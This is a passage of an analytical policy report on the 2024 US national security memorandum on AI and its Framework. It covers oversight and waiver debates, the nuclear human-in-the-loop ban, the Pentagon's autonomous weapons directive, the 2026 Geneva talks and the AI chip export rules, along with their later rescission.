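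Critics differed over who should oversee the agencies' use of AI. Brianna Rosen objected that intelligence agencies would run the waiver process and assess their own work, and she noted the lack of a mandatory external oversight board. Toomey and Patel pointed to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an existing federal body that examines counter-terrorism programmes. Neither document mentions it. Ashley Deeks calls national security AI a "double black box" because agencies use hard-to-explain systems in secret operations. She suggested that officials from several agencies, under the National Security Council, should generally review high-impact operations, with a high bar for avoiding that review. She had also argued for a law on high-risk national security AI.

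Her interagency review would be the easiest of these changes to reconcile with secrecy, since the reviewers would already have security clearances. But the reviewers would all still work for the president. A law would be harder to adopt, though it would remain in force under a president who disagreed with it.

The Framework required military AI to follow a 2023 political declaration in which the United States had promised to minimise unintended bias. Thompson Chengeta, a law professor at Liverpool John Moores University, argued that under international human rights law states must eliminate discrimination, whether or not they intend it.

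### The case that the balance was right

Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* quotes Michael Horowitz, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon until shortly before the memorandum came out. He said the memorandum did "a good job of balancing" clear limits with rapid adoption where agencies could check that a tool was safe. He added that the Defense Department had decades of experience using AI and writing policies for its safe use.

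His argument is strongest for military tools such as the casualty software, where a reliable system helps both the commander and the civilians near the target. The Pentagon had ethical principles for AI and a policy on autonomous weapons before 2024, but it was slower to produce general AI policy. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that a policy the deputy secretary had ordered in February 2022 was overdue and still in draft in June 2024.

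Horowitz and Toomey were also largely discussing different problems. Horowitz was concerned with whether an agency could show that its AI worked, while Toomey was concerned with what happened to people when it didn't.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was more favourable. While at the White House, he had co-written an earlier statement of principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made an exception for national security. He was therefore encouraged that the Framework prohibited any uses at all, particularly emotion detection, and he thought its protections went well beyond what the law required. But he worried that the Framework's exceptions might turn out to be large.

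He also liked that officials could update the Framework more easily than the memorandum, so the rules could keep up with the technology. The same procedure would have let a later administration remove a ban without asking Congress or replacing the memorandum. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute also welcomed the flexibility, but he wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists so that they did not unduly limit useful work.

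By June 2026 Horowitz was concerned about who would enforce the rules. In his part of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he wrote that human accountability "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances". He was discussing Trump's replacement memo, but the point applies at least as well to Biden's Framework, which agencies enforced almost entirely themselves. This concern also brings Horowitz closer to Toomey, since the usual reason for external oversight is that insiders may not restrain themselves.

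### What agencies did under the Framework

The Framework's minimum practices took effect on 22 April 2025, about 13 months before Trump rescinded the memorandum. No agency appears to have published a count of its waivers or an inventory of its high-impact uses, and the published evidence consists mainly of internal rules. Outsiders therefore don't know how many waivers officials granted or whether every agency completed its assessments.

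The intelligence agencies produced the best of these rules. On the day Biden signed the memorandum, the Intelligence Community's interim guidance (2024) on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, already required agencies to follow the Framework. Staff could not prompt such a model for a prohibited purpose, or acquire one unless its value outweighed the risks they could not reduce. The guidance also applied older surveillance rules to chatbots. If an analyst's prompt brought up personal information the agency did not already hold, and the analyst saved or used it, the agency should normally treat it as newly collected intelligence.

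On 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office, his director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, signed a directive that made the Framework part of the intelligence agencies' permanent rules. The directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), required a common system for managing risk that included at least the Framework's restrictions and practices. Each agency had to audit its AI periodically, record its models in a central registry and report any waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. That officer had to make the waiver available to the director's civil-liberties officer. Officials outside the agency that granted a waiver would therefore see its details, but those officials were still within the intelligence community.

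The directive survived the change of president with small amendments. The original version, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the head of the intelligence community's diversity office a role in checking compliance with anti-discrimination law. Trump's officials removed that role under his orders against diversity programmes, but kept the references to the memorandum and the Framework. They apparently reviewed the text and left the safeguards in place, which is evidence that the rules formally remained in effect, though not that agencies followed them.

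The Pentagon published less. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported that the department had issued no waivers from the budget office's rules and did not plan to issue any for the time being. It did not address waivers under the Framework. The department was still writing department-wide guidance on the memorandum's minimum practices. It was also building an internal inventory of AI uses, which the law allowed it to keep from the public.

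In August 2025 the deputy defence secretary placed the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who would have decided on waivers, under the head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls this "an effective demotion". One stated purpose of the move was to deliver new technology faster, which may have made it harder for the officer to insist on safeguards that caused delay.

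Uncertainty about the memorandum's future gave agencies another reason not to put much work into it. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Trump's January 2025 order to lead to a re-evaluation of the memorandum. In December, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, still called its fate "uncertain" in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025). He also criticised agencies' "sweeping discretion" to waive its safeguards.

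By then Congress was writing some rules of its own into the yearly defence act. Heads of intelligence agencies would have to track how well their AI performed, including whether it was safe, fair and lawful. Toh called these requirements "threadbare" compared with the Framework, because they did not specify how to carry out the checks. Congress neither removed nor endorsed the Framework's waivers. The act also required the Pentagon to have a standard method for assessing the AI models it already used, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. The act did less than Deeks had asked for, but a president could not revoke it alone.

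Independent researchers had little information about the military's use of AI. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, found that the military's AI inventories were secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects as of 2023. They called Biden's rules "inadequate to begin with". They also reported that the Pentagon had sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of harm to civilians. Those cuts matter because the Framework's requirement for rigorous testing of casualty software has little effect if there is no one to do the testing.

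On 4 June 2026, the day before Trump rescinded the memorandum, Guariglia (2026) of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation testified about the rapid spread of AI in the military and intelligence agencies. He questioned whether the agencies were meeting their obligations on transparency, accountability and civil liberties. Nineteen months after the Framework came out, the public still had no figures for judging whether they were.

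Trump's replacement memorandum has no comparable framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Yet *SI Ethics*, a page on the intelligence community's public website, still lists Biden's framework, with "AI" in its title changed to "SI" for "Super Intelligence". The page does not state whether agencies still have to follow the framework.

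## Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Arms-control experts wanted to keep the Framework's nuclear ban, the only one of its nine bans without an exception. But within three weeks of the Framework's release, Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association argued that the ban left open several ways AI could help start a nuclear war. On autonomous weapons, Biden added almost nothing to the rules the Pentagon already had.

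### The ban and its origin

The ban prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing the president means collecting satellite and radar signals, judging whether they show an attack, and reporting the result. Executing a decision means checking that an order comes from the president and passing it to the crews who launch the missiles. The wording therefore covers the steps before and after the decision as well as the decision itself.

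In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The Framework turned that promise into a prohibition on agencies. Like the other bans, the prohibition covered only intentional breaches. If officers gradually came to approve a computer's warnings without reading them, the ban would not have applied, because nobody would have intended to remove the human.

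Agencies gave up very little under the ban. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. In every known system of nuclear command, with the possible partial exception of Russia's, a leader gives the order and a chain of people passes it on. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that it may still be in use.

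### Biden and Xi in Lima

American officials wanted every nuclear power to accept the rule. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a technology director at the National Security Council, disclosed that Chinese officials had rejected the American position at the Geneva talks the month before. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. According to China's account, both presidents stressed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

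The Arms Control Association, citing Bloomberg, called this a renewed commitment, but if Chhabra was right, Xi changed his government's position 23 days after Biden signed the memorandum. That is weak evidence against Brianna Rosen's worry that the memorandum's competitive language would make it harder to agree on common rules with China, although this rule did not require China to give up anything it was known to want.

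The Lima statement is narrower than the American rule because it does not cover the information that leads to a decision. Britain's promise to keep "human political control" of its weapons has the same gap, while France has endorsed wording close to the American rule. There is also no way to check that a country is complying. Satellites can count submarines and missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* therefore concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be unverifiable.

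### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Klare and Liang published their objection in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* on 12 November 2024. They complained that governments had explained too little about how they would apply the rule. They also thought that AI in non-nuclear systems could make nuclear war more likely.

Their first concern was decision-support software, which analyzes battlefield data and gives commanders a list of possible actions. The Pentagon's plan for linking its conventional forces includes connecting them, "where appropriate", with its nuclear command systems. Some overlap is unavoidable because nuclear forces depend on conventional ones for support. An enemy's systems overlap too, so human planners are supposed to check whether a conventional strike might hit something the enemy needs for its nuclear forces. Software with faulty code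 or incomplete data may give that danger too little weight. If the planning software and the weapons both act partly on their own, there may be no one responsible for catching the mistake.

Klare and Liang worried about drone swarms for a different reason. A country feels secure against a surprise attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive for it to strike back. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could threaten that security by searching for mobile land-based launchers while AI combines the results with radar and satellite data. Missile submarines are less exposed and should stay hard to find for some time, because the sensors for tracking them are still immature.

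Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and believes that 20 must survive to deter an attack. If its rival can destroy 60, 40 survive, which is 20 more than the country needs. If drones allow the rival to destroy 90, only 10 survive. The country can build another 100 launchers, which takes years, or it can prepare to fire on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. Klare and Liang thought such a country might at first put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. Its leader would then have only minutes to find out whether a warning was false.

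The third problem is training data. Very little real-world data on nuclear operations exists, so developers would have to train early-warning software largely on simulations. If most of those simulations show an all-out surprise attack, the software may mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. An enemy could also secretly corrupt the training data (data poisoning). Even a failed attempt is dangerous, because a country that wrongly believes it has blinded its enemy's warning system may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

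An accident in November 1979 supports this third concern. Someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have called the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the sensors could discover the mistake. A leader who sees only a computer's confident conclusion is in the loop but cannot check it. People also tend to trust computers too much.

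The American wording partly addresses this point, since a fully automatic warning system would seem to remove people from the actions that inform the president. But the rule did not specify which actions were "critical", so officials could have argued that one analyst glancing at a screen was enough human involvement.

### A crisis in five steps

Klare and Liang described a crisis in which one nuclear power launches a limited strike on another's conventional forces. The hypothetical case below combines that crisis with their other two concerns.

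1. Country B sinks one of Country A's warships. A's leaders decide to destroy the command posts that direct B's anti-ship missiles, and they want to avoid anything nuclear.
2. A's planning software proposes 40 targets. The staff has an hour to check them, or 90 seconds for each. One is a radio station that also carries orders to B's nuclear forces, but the software's data list it as purely conventional, and the staff approves it.
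3. A's missiles destroy the station. Meanwhile A's unarmed drones, searching for anti-ship missiles, fly over a forest where B hides its mobile nuclear launchers. One drone develops a fault and crashes into a launcher.
4. B's generals lose contact with part of their nuclear force and see drones above the rest. Their warning software learned from simulations in which the enemy always cut communications first, and it reports that a nuclear attack has probably begun.
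5. B's leader has ten minutes to decide whether to fire the missiles or risk losing them.

Both countries keep a human in the loop, since people approve every target and a person decides whether to launch. The Framework's nuclear ban would not have prevented A's mistake in step 2, because that mistake concerned a conventional strike. The Framework's data checks and realistic tests for high-impact uses might have prevented it, but an agency would be most tempted to waive them in a crisis.

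Klare and Liang did not estimate how likely such a chain of events is. If the wrong target, the drone crash and the false warning each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would happen in one in 1,000 crises. But the first two help to cause the third. If they raised the chance of a false warning to one in two, all three would happen in one in 200 crises, and B's leader might still decide to wait.

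### What Klare and Liang recommended

Klare and Liang wanted the United States to keep the human-in-the-loop rule and all other nuclear powers to affirm it. They also proposed four further measures:

- Nuclear powers should separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry the warning from one to the other.
- While the United States replaces its ageing nuclear command systems, it should keep their several layers of human oversight and leave out software functions they do not need.
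- Washington and Moscow should resume the nuclear talks that Washington suspended after Russia invaded Ukraine, and start similar ones with China.
- Binding international rules should require human oversight of autonomous weapons at all times, and any weapon that loses radio contact with its controllers should switch itself off.

In the hypothetical crisis, separating the systems would give someone on B's side a chance to ask why no radar had detected any missiles. It would also add a minute or two of delay, which matters most to a country that plans to launch on warning.

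The rule on radio contact would limit armed forces much more than the nuclear ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons would let armed forces operate where communications are poor or cut off. A drone that had to switch itself off when it lost contact would be useless there, and an enemy could stop a whole swarm with a jammer. A government trying to win a military race therefore has a strong reason to refuse this rule, whereas it would lose almost nothing by accepting the nuclear ban.

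*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* takes a more favourable view of AI in nuclear forces. AI could predict when parts will fail, help control access to weapons, and resolve conflicting warning signals faster. The danger of a false warning also depends on which weapons a country has. A country without missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can easily hit, would have less need to launch on warning, regardless of how good its software was. If officials applied Klare and Liang's advice about new software too broadly, they might lose some of AI's benefits.

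### Directive 3000.09

The Framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The version in force when Biden signed the memorandum was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what the operator does:

| Kind of weapon | Role of the operator | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets | Human in the loop |
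| Human-supervised autonomous | Can watch the weapon and stop an attack | Human on the loop |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets by itself | Human out of the loop |

The nuclear rule required a human in the loop, but the directive permits all three kinds. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

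Every weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require manual control. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a road for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. Nobody approves each attack, but the commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and that may be enough.

The Congressional Research Service says a weapon must also work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off the attack or ask the operator what to do. If machine learning changes how it operates, the Pentagon must test it again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military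 need".

On paper this is stricter than the Framework, which let a single chief AI officer grant a waiver. Outsiders know little about how it works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no project had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had granted waivers. The department still shares little information, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

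By law, the defence secretary must notify Congress of any change to the directive and any waiver, and must report to it every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it excludes reconnaissance drones that follow nuclear launchers and may exclude software that only proposes targets. The nuclear ban does not cover them either, so one of Klare and Liang's three concerns is outside both policies and a second may be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close part of this gap by treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

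### What the omission implies for the two readings

Many arms-control activists worried most about autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense noted in 2024, yet Biden placed no significant new limits on them. That fits the view that the memorandum put winning the race first, since such weapons could matter a great deal in a war with China. But the Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons only 21 months earlier, and a second set of rules might have confused people. Biden also left that directive alone, though he could have ordered the Pentagon to loosen it if he had wanted speed above all else.

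The omission is harder to reconcile with the reading that emphasizes safety institutions. AISI had no role in testing weapons, and Biden created no new body to review them. The lasting safeguards in this field came from the Pentagon's own policy and from Congress.

In October 2024 Biden repeated a nuclear commitment from 2022 and deferred to a 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, so neither subject supports the claim that the memorandum changed American policy. Because the weapons rules were in a separate directive, they stayed in force when Trump rescinded the memorandum, and he had to order the Pentagon to rewrite them.

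### The nuclear rule after the repeal

Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11, which almost certainly includes the Framework and its nuclear ban. The White House text doesn't mention nuclear weapons or a human in the loop. Trump does promise to safeguard the constitutional chain of command, which the text defines as a succession of individuals, so the administration presumably still expects people to give and pass on orders. He also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which may contain a nuclear rule.

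Congress had already put part of the rule into law. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards. One of them is the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Encode, an AI safety group that helped develop the provision, overstated its effect when it announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensures human control over final authorisation. The provision's "should not" is weaker than a prohibition, the section contains no penalty, and its principle of human action covers executing a decision but not informing it.

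A Senate committee approved a firmer rule in June 2026 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Its draft of the next defence act would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. Liang was unsure whether the full Congress would pass the new rules.

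| Text | Status | Covers the decision or its execution | Covers the information behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Biden administration policy | Yes | Yes |
| Framework, October 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political commitment | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statement of policy in law | Yes | No |
| Senate committee text, June 2026 | Draft | Yes | No |

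A limited form of the rule therefore remains law. It is not publicly known whether the Trump administration also keeps people involved in assessing a warning, which was the part of the rule closest to Klare and Liang's concerns.

### The rewrite of the weapons directive

Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and there was no public report that it had met or missed the deadline. Hegseth must by law tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress may know more than the public does.

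Under NSPM-11, the update has to fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the same policy requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Under these instructions, the Pentagon could either keep or weaken the requirement for appropriate human judgement. Hegseth had already told the department in January to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to its dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

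Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would stop autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that an accident could make the United States lose access to foreign bases and airspace, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Like Jake Sullivan, Gallego recommended caution as a way to protect American power.

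Other critics focused on the wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wanted the Pentagon to update its definitions because people still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. Advocates wanted Congress to act, writing in ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law did not clearly stop AI weapons from selecting and killing a person "without real human control".

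The Senate committee's draft would address some of this. According to Liang, it would write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and create a register of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on an office for much of the testing, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

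Preparations to use such weapons went ahead without a published update. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September, and an internal memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The 128 participating states reached the deal after five days of talks and a night of negotiation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding, The News International's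 *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch found the result disappointing. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws was also disappointed, but said it "could have been much worse".

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The forum works by consensus, so a few large arms producers can weaken a text that most members support. The United States resisted binding rules in 2026, as it had under Biden, whose State Department preferred a voluntary declaration on military AI. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed that declaration.

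Klare and Liang's proposal that weapons switch themselves off when they lose contact depends on the binding rules that Washington opposed. They also observed in 2024 that the international talks focused mainly on breaches of the laws of war and much less on nuclear risks. Unless the drafters widen its scope, even a binding agreement in 2028 could leave countries free to use unarmed drones to track each other's nuclear launchers.

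## Chip controls and the response of China hawks

China hawks want the United States to keep advanced technology away from China and stay well ahead of it. If the memorandum put winning the race first, they should have been among its strongest supporters. Most of the competitiveness advocates who reviewed it approved, though several thought it did too little. The best-known hawks in Congress don't appear to have published a judgement of the memorandum. They said much more about the global plan for chip exports that Jake Sullivan previewed at the memorandum's launch.

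### Protection from spies and foreign investors

Biden put the measures aimed at foreign rivals in subsection 3.2. He assumed that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American AI and use it for their own security, and he listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking as methods they have used before. He did not name China there, but Bill Drexel of CNAS did in his comment on the passage, writing that China had made exploiting American science a staple of its strategy. Drexel thought the problem was especially acute for frontier models because they cost so much to build and are so easy to copy.

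Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said the memorandum made threats to the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", with more resources and staff to counter them. The more cautious public text orders a review of intelligence priorities and recommendations for detecting such threats better, but doesn't specify how high they should rank. The classified annex may go further. The memorandum also requires officials to give AI developers timely warnings about hackers and spies.

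Allen and Goldston of CSIS cited a 2022 breach to show how exposed the industry was. A criminal gang broke into Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, and took chip designs, source code and the passwords of more than 71,000 employees. Nvidia says it has improved its security since, but a state intelligence service would have more time and money than that gang.

Chip controls cannot prevent this kind of loss. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, pointed out that a rival who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, does not need to train its own. The American lead in computing power would then give no advantage. She doubted that data centres could keep out skilled state hackers without more help from the security agencies.

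The intelligence agencies also had to list the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power could disrupt, and other departments had to help reduce the risks. Michael Depp of CNAS thought this problem got relatively little attention because most of the chain runs through allied countries. But he worried that bad weather or sabotage could still shut down an allied factory.

Biden relied on an existing committee of agencies to review foreign investments for security risks. He told it to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to methods of training AI or to advances in algorithms and hardware. Suppose a foreign fund buys a tenth of a small AI company and gets a seat on its board. Even if the fund never uses the company's computers, its director could read board papers describing how the company halved its training costs. The memorandum told reviewers to treat that knowledge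 as worth protecting.

But they only had to do so "as appropriate". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, wanted a firmer rule. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, asked Congress to ban board seats and information rights for China-based investors in all strategic technologies.

### How the competitors' camp judged the memorandum

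Daniel Castro, who welcomed the memorandum as a reminder of what the country could lose, thought its strongest measures were those on the American AI industry, including AISI's testing of frontier models. At least one strong supporter of competition, then, did not think testing would slow the industry. His main complaint was that Biden had ignored one of the biggest threats to the country's lead, the American antitrust regulators who wanted to break up large technology companies and investigate chipmakers.

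Castro also said the plans for international rules ring "hollow". He wrote that the European Union was adopting stricter rules that might hurt American companies, and that American proclamations were unlikely to sway China. The Future of Life Institute had wanted more cooperation with rivals, so Biden's diplomacy disappointed people on both sides of the argument.

The R Street Institute supported fast adoption but was wary of safeguards that might slow it. Its *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, published the day the memorandum was released, recommended watching AISI's larger role carefully because the office would bring the Commerce Department into national security. A later R Street analysis was more favorable, calling the memorandum a strategic milestone that tried to avoid overregulation and bureaucratic delay. It counted AISI's new duties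 among the protections for America's technological edge.

Paul Scharre makes a more serious criticism of American policy. He estimates that American laboratories are 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the Pentagon is five to ten years behind industry. On his figures, if an American laboratory built a new system today, a Chinese laboratory would match it within two years, while the Pentagon would take at least five to start using the American version. The Chinese army could then take three years to adopt its own version and still have it as soon as the Pentagon did. Chip controls might add a year to the laboratory's lead, but they would not shorten the Pentagon's delay.

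Scharre added that the American lead was probably smaller than the memorandum implied, because companies were releasing capable models for anyone to download. He also called barriers to skilled immigration the country's "biggest own-goal" in the competition. Biden had ordered at least part of what Scharre wanted on both adoption and immigration.

Sam Bresnick of CSET found that Biden's memorandum did not specify which military uses the most advanced models would make possible, and most of those uses were still unproven. The memorandum also did not cover smaller models that run on drones and other equipment, which already had many applications. Someone planning for a war over Taiwan might reasonably have cared more about those applications.

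The Republican Party openly opposed Biden's AI policy, mainly the 2023 order, which its election platform promised to repeal. Allen and Goldston noted that parts of the memorandum were consistent with Trump's statements. In September 2024 he had said he wanted to double the country's electricity capacity quickly to compete with China on AI. His party could therefore object to rules for American companies and still agree with much of Biden's approach to electricity and foreign rivals.

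### A call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China commission went much further than Biden. The first recommendation in its technology chapter was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which by the commission's definition would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The government would sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so manufacturers would have to fill the project's orders before others.

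The memorandum contains nothing on that scale. Biden asked agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities, encourage investment and speed up permits. In CNAS's commentary, Vivek Chilukuri had written that frontier AI "isn't the Manhattan Project", because a handful of private companies were building it and selling it mostly to other private companies. He wanted Washington and those companies to cooperate in a new way. The commission apparently thought public money could make the companies' work more like a wartime programme.

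The commission offered little evidence of such a race. It found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China's results in AI were mixed. None of its key findings concerns a Chinese programme to build general intelligence first. The recommendation nonetheless reflected the mood in Washington. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China and that there was little interest in regulating AI companies.

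The memorandum was moderate compared with this proposal. That slightly weakens the case that it put winning the race ahead of safety, since Biden could have ordered much more if he had wanted to win regardless of the consequences. But he could not have funded a programme of that size without Congress, so his restraint may partly reflect a lack of money.

### The export plan that Sullivan previewed

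The day before the launch, Sullivan had described the administration's approach to trade at the Brookings Institution. According to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024), he wanted to keep companies from selling advanced technology that could give rivals a military advantage. But he called it a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rival powers traded almost nothing.

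At the launch, Sullivan applied the same idea worldwide under the slogan "protect and promote". A coming plan would cover exports of the most advanced chips, while giving other countries access to plenty of less advanced computing power for medicine, farming and manufacturing. It would also set security standards for partnerships between American AI companies and other countries. Sullivan argued that China was building digital systems that allowed surveillance and censorship. He wanted to offer countries something better before they committed to China's version, because switching later would be expensive.

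Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS pointed out a problem with this two days after Sullivan's Brookings talk. Recent controls on who could import advanced chips had made several countries fear that Washington alone would decide which of them could have advanced AI, and some had responded by trying to build their own. Gertz wanted the government to show that it would not "cavalierly overuse" export controls. Customers who fear losing access to American chips may buy from China even if the American chips are better.

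### The AI diffusion rule

The Commerce Department released the plan, known as the AI diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It divided the world into close allies, countries of concern such as China, and everyone else. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the main limits, counted in advanced GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

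| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 key allies and partners | None |
| Anyone placing a small order outside countries of concern | No licence needed up to about 1,700 chips |
| Buyers without trusted status in other countries | 50,000 chips per country |
| The same buyers, if their government signs an agreement with Washington | 100,000 chips per country |
| A trusted company based in any country that is not of concern | 320,000 chips over two years |
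| A trusted company based in a close ally or partner | 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a country outside that group |
| Countries of concern | Existing controls continue, with fewer loopholes |

Suppose a country in the large middle group has a university that wants 1,000 chips and a cloud company that wants 60,000. The university can order its chips without a licence, and they do not count against the national cap. The cloud company's order exceeds the 50,000 chips allowed for all ordinary buyers in the country. The company can ask its government to sign an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and security, which doubles the cap, or it can meet strict security standards and apply for trusted status. Either way, the United States gets better protection for its chips in return for selling more of them.

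The rule also restricted exports of model weights. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) called these restrictions the first export controls on AI models. They applied only to advanced models whose weights companies keep private, and developers could still publish the weights of open models.

All this closely fits the view that competition came first. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and frontier models to be trained in the United States. Biden's officials also gave weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance as reasons for controlling AI, but the rule protected against them mainly by keeping the technology away from rivals, and it did nothing to make American models safer when American companies held them.

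Many American technology companies had warned that the rule would hurt them, but the leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, John Moolenaar (a Michigan Republican) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (an Illinois Democrat), supported it before it came out. Their letter of 2 January, published in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Express Support and Call For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025), asked for stricter conditions: no advanced American GPUs for any country with a Chinese military base, and restrictions on private model weights for any country that hosted Huawei's cloud computers. Both hawks clearly thought Biden was competing with China and wanted him to press harder.

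### Two ways to win

The Trump administration thought the same rule would make the US lose the race. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on 8 May 2025, "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go." Five days later, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Gertz had given a similar warning in October.

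The department promised to withdraw the rule through a formal regulation and to replace it, and told its enforcement staff not to enforce the old rule in the meantime. It also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models, and ways to prevent smuggling.

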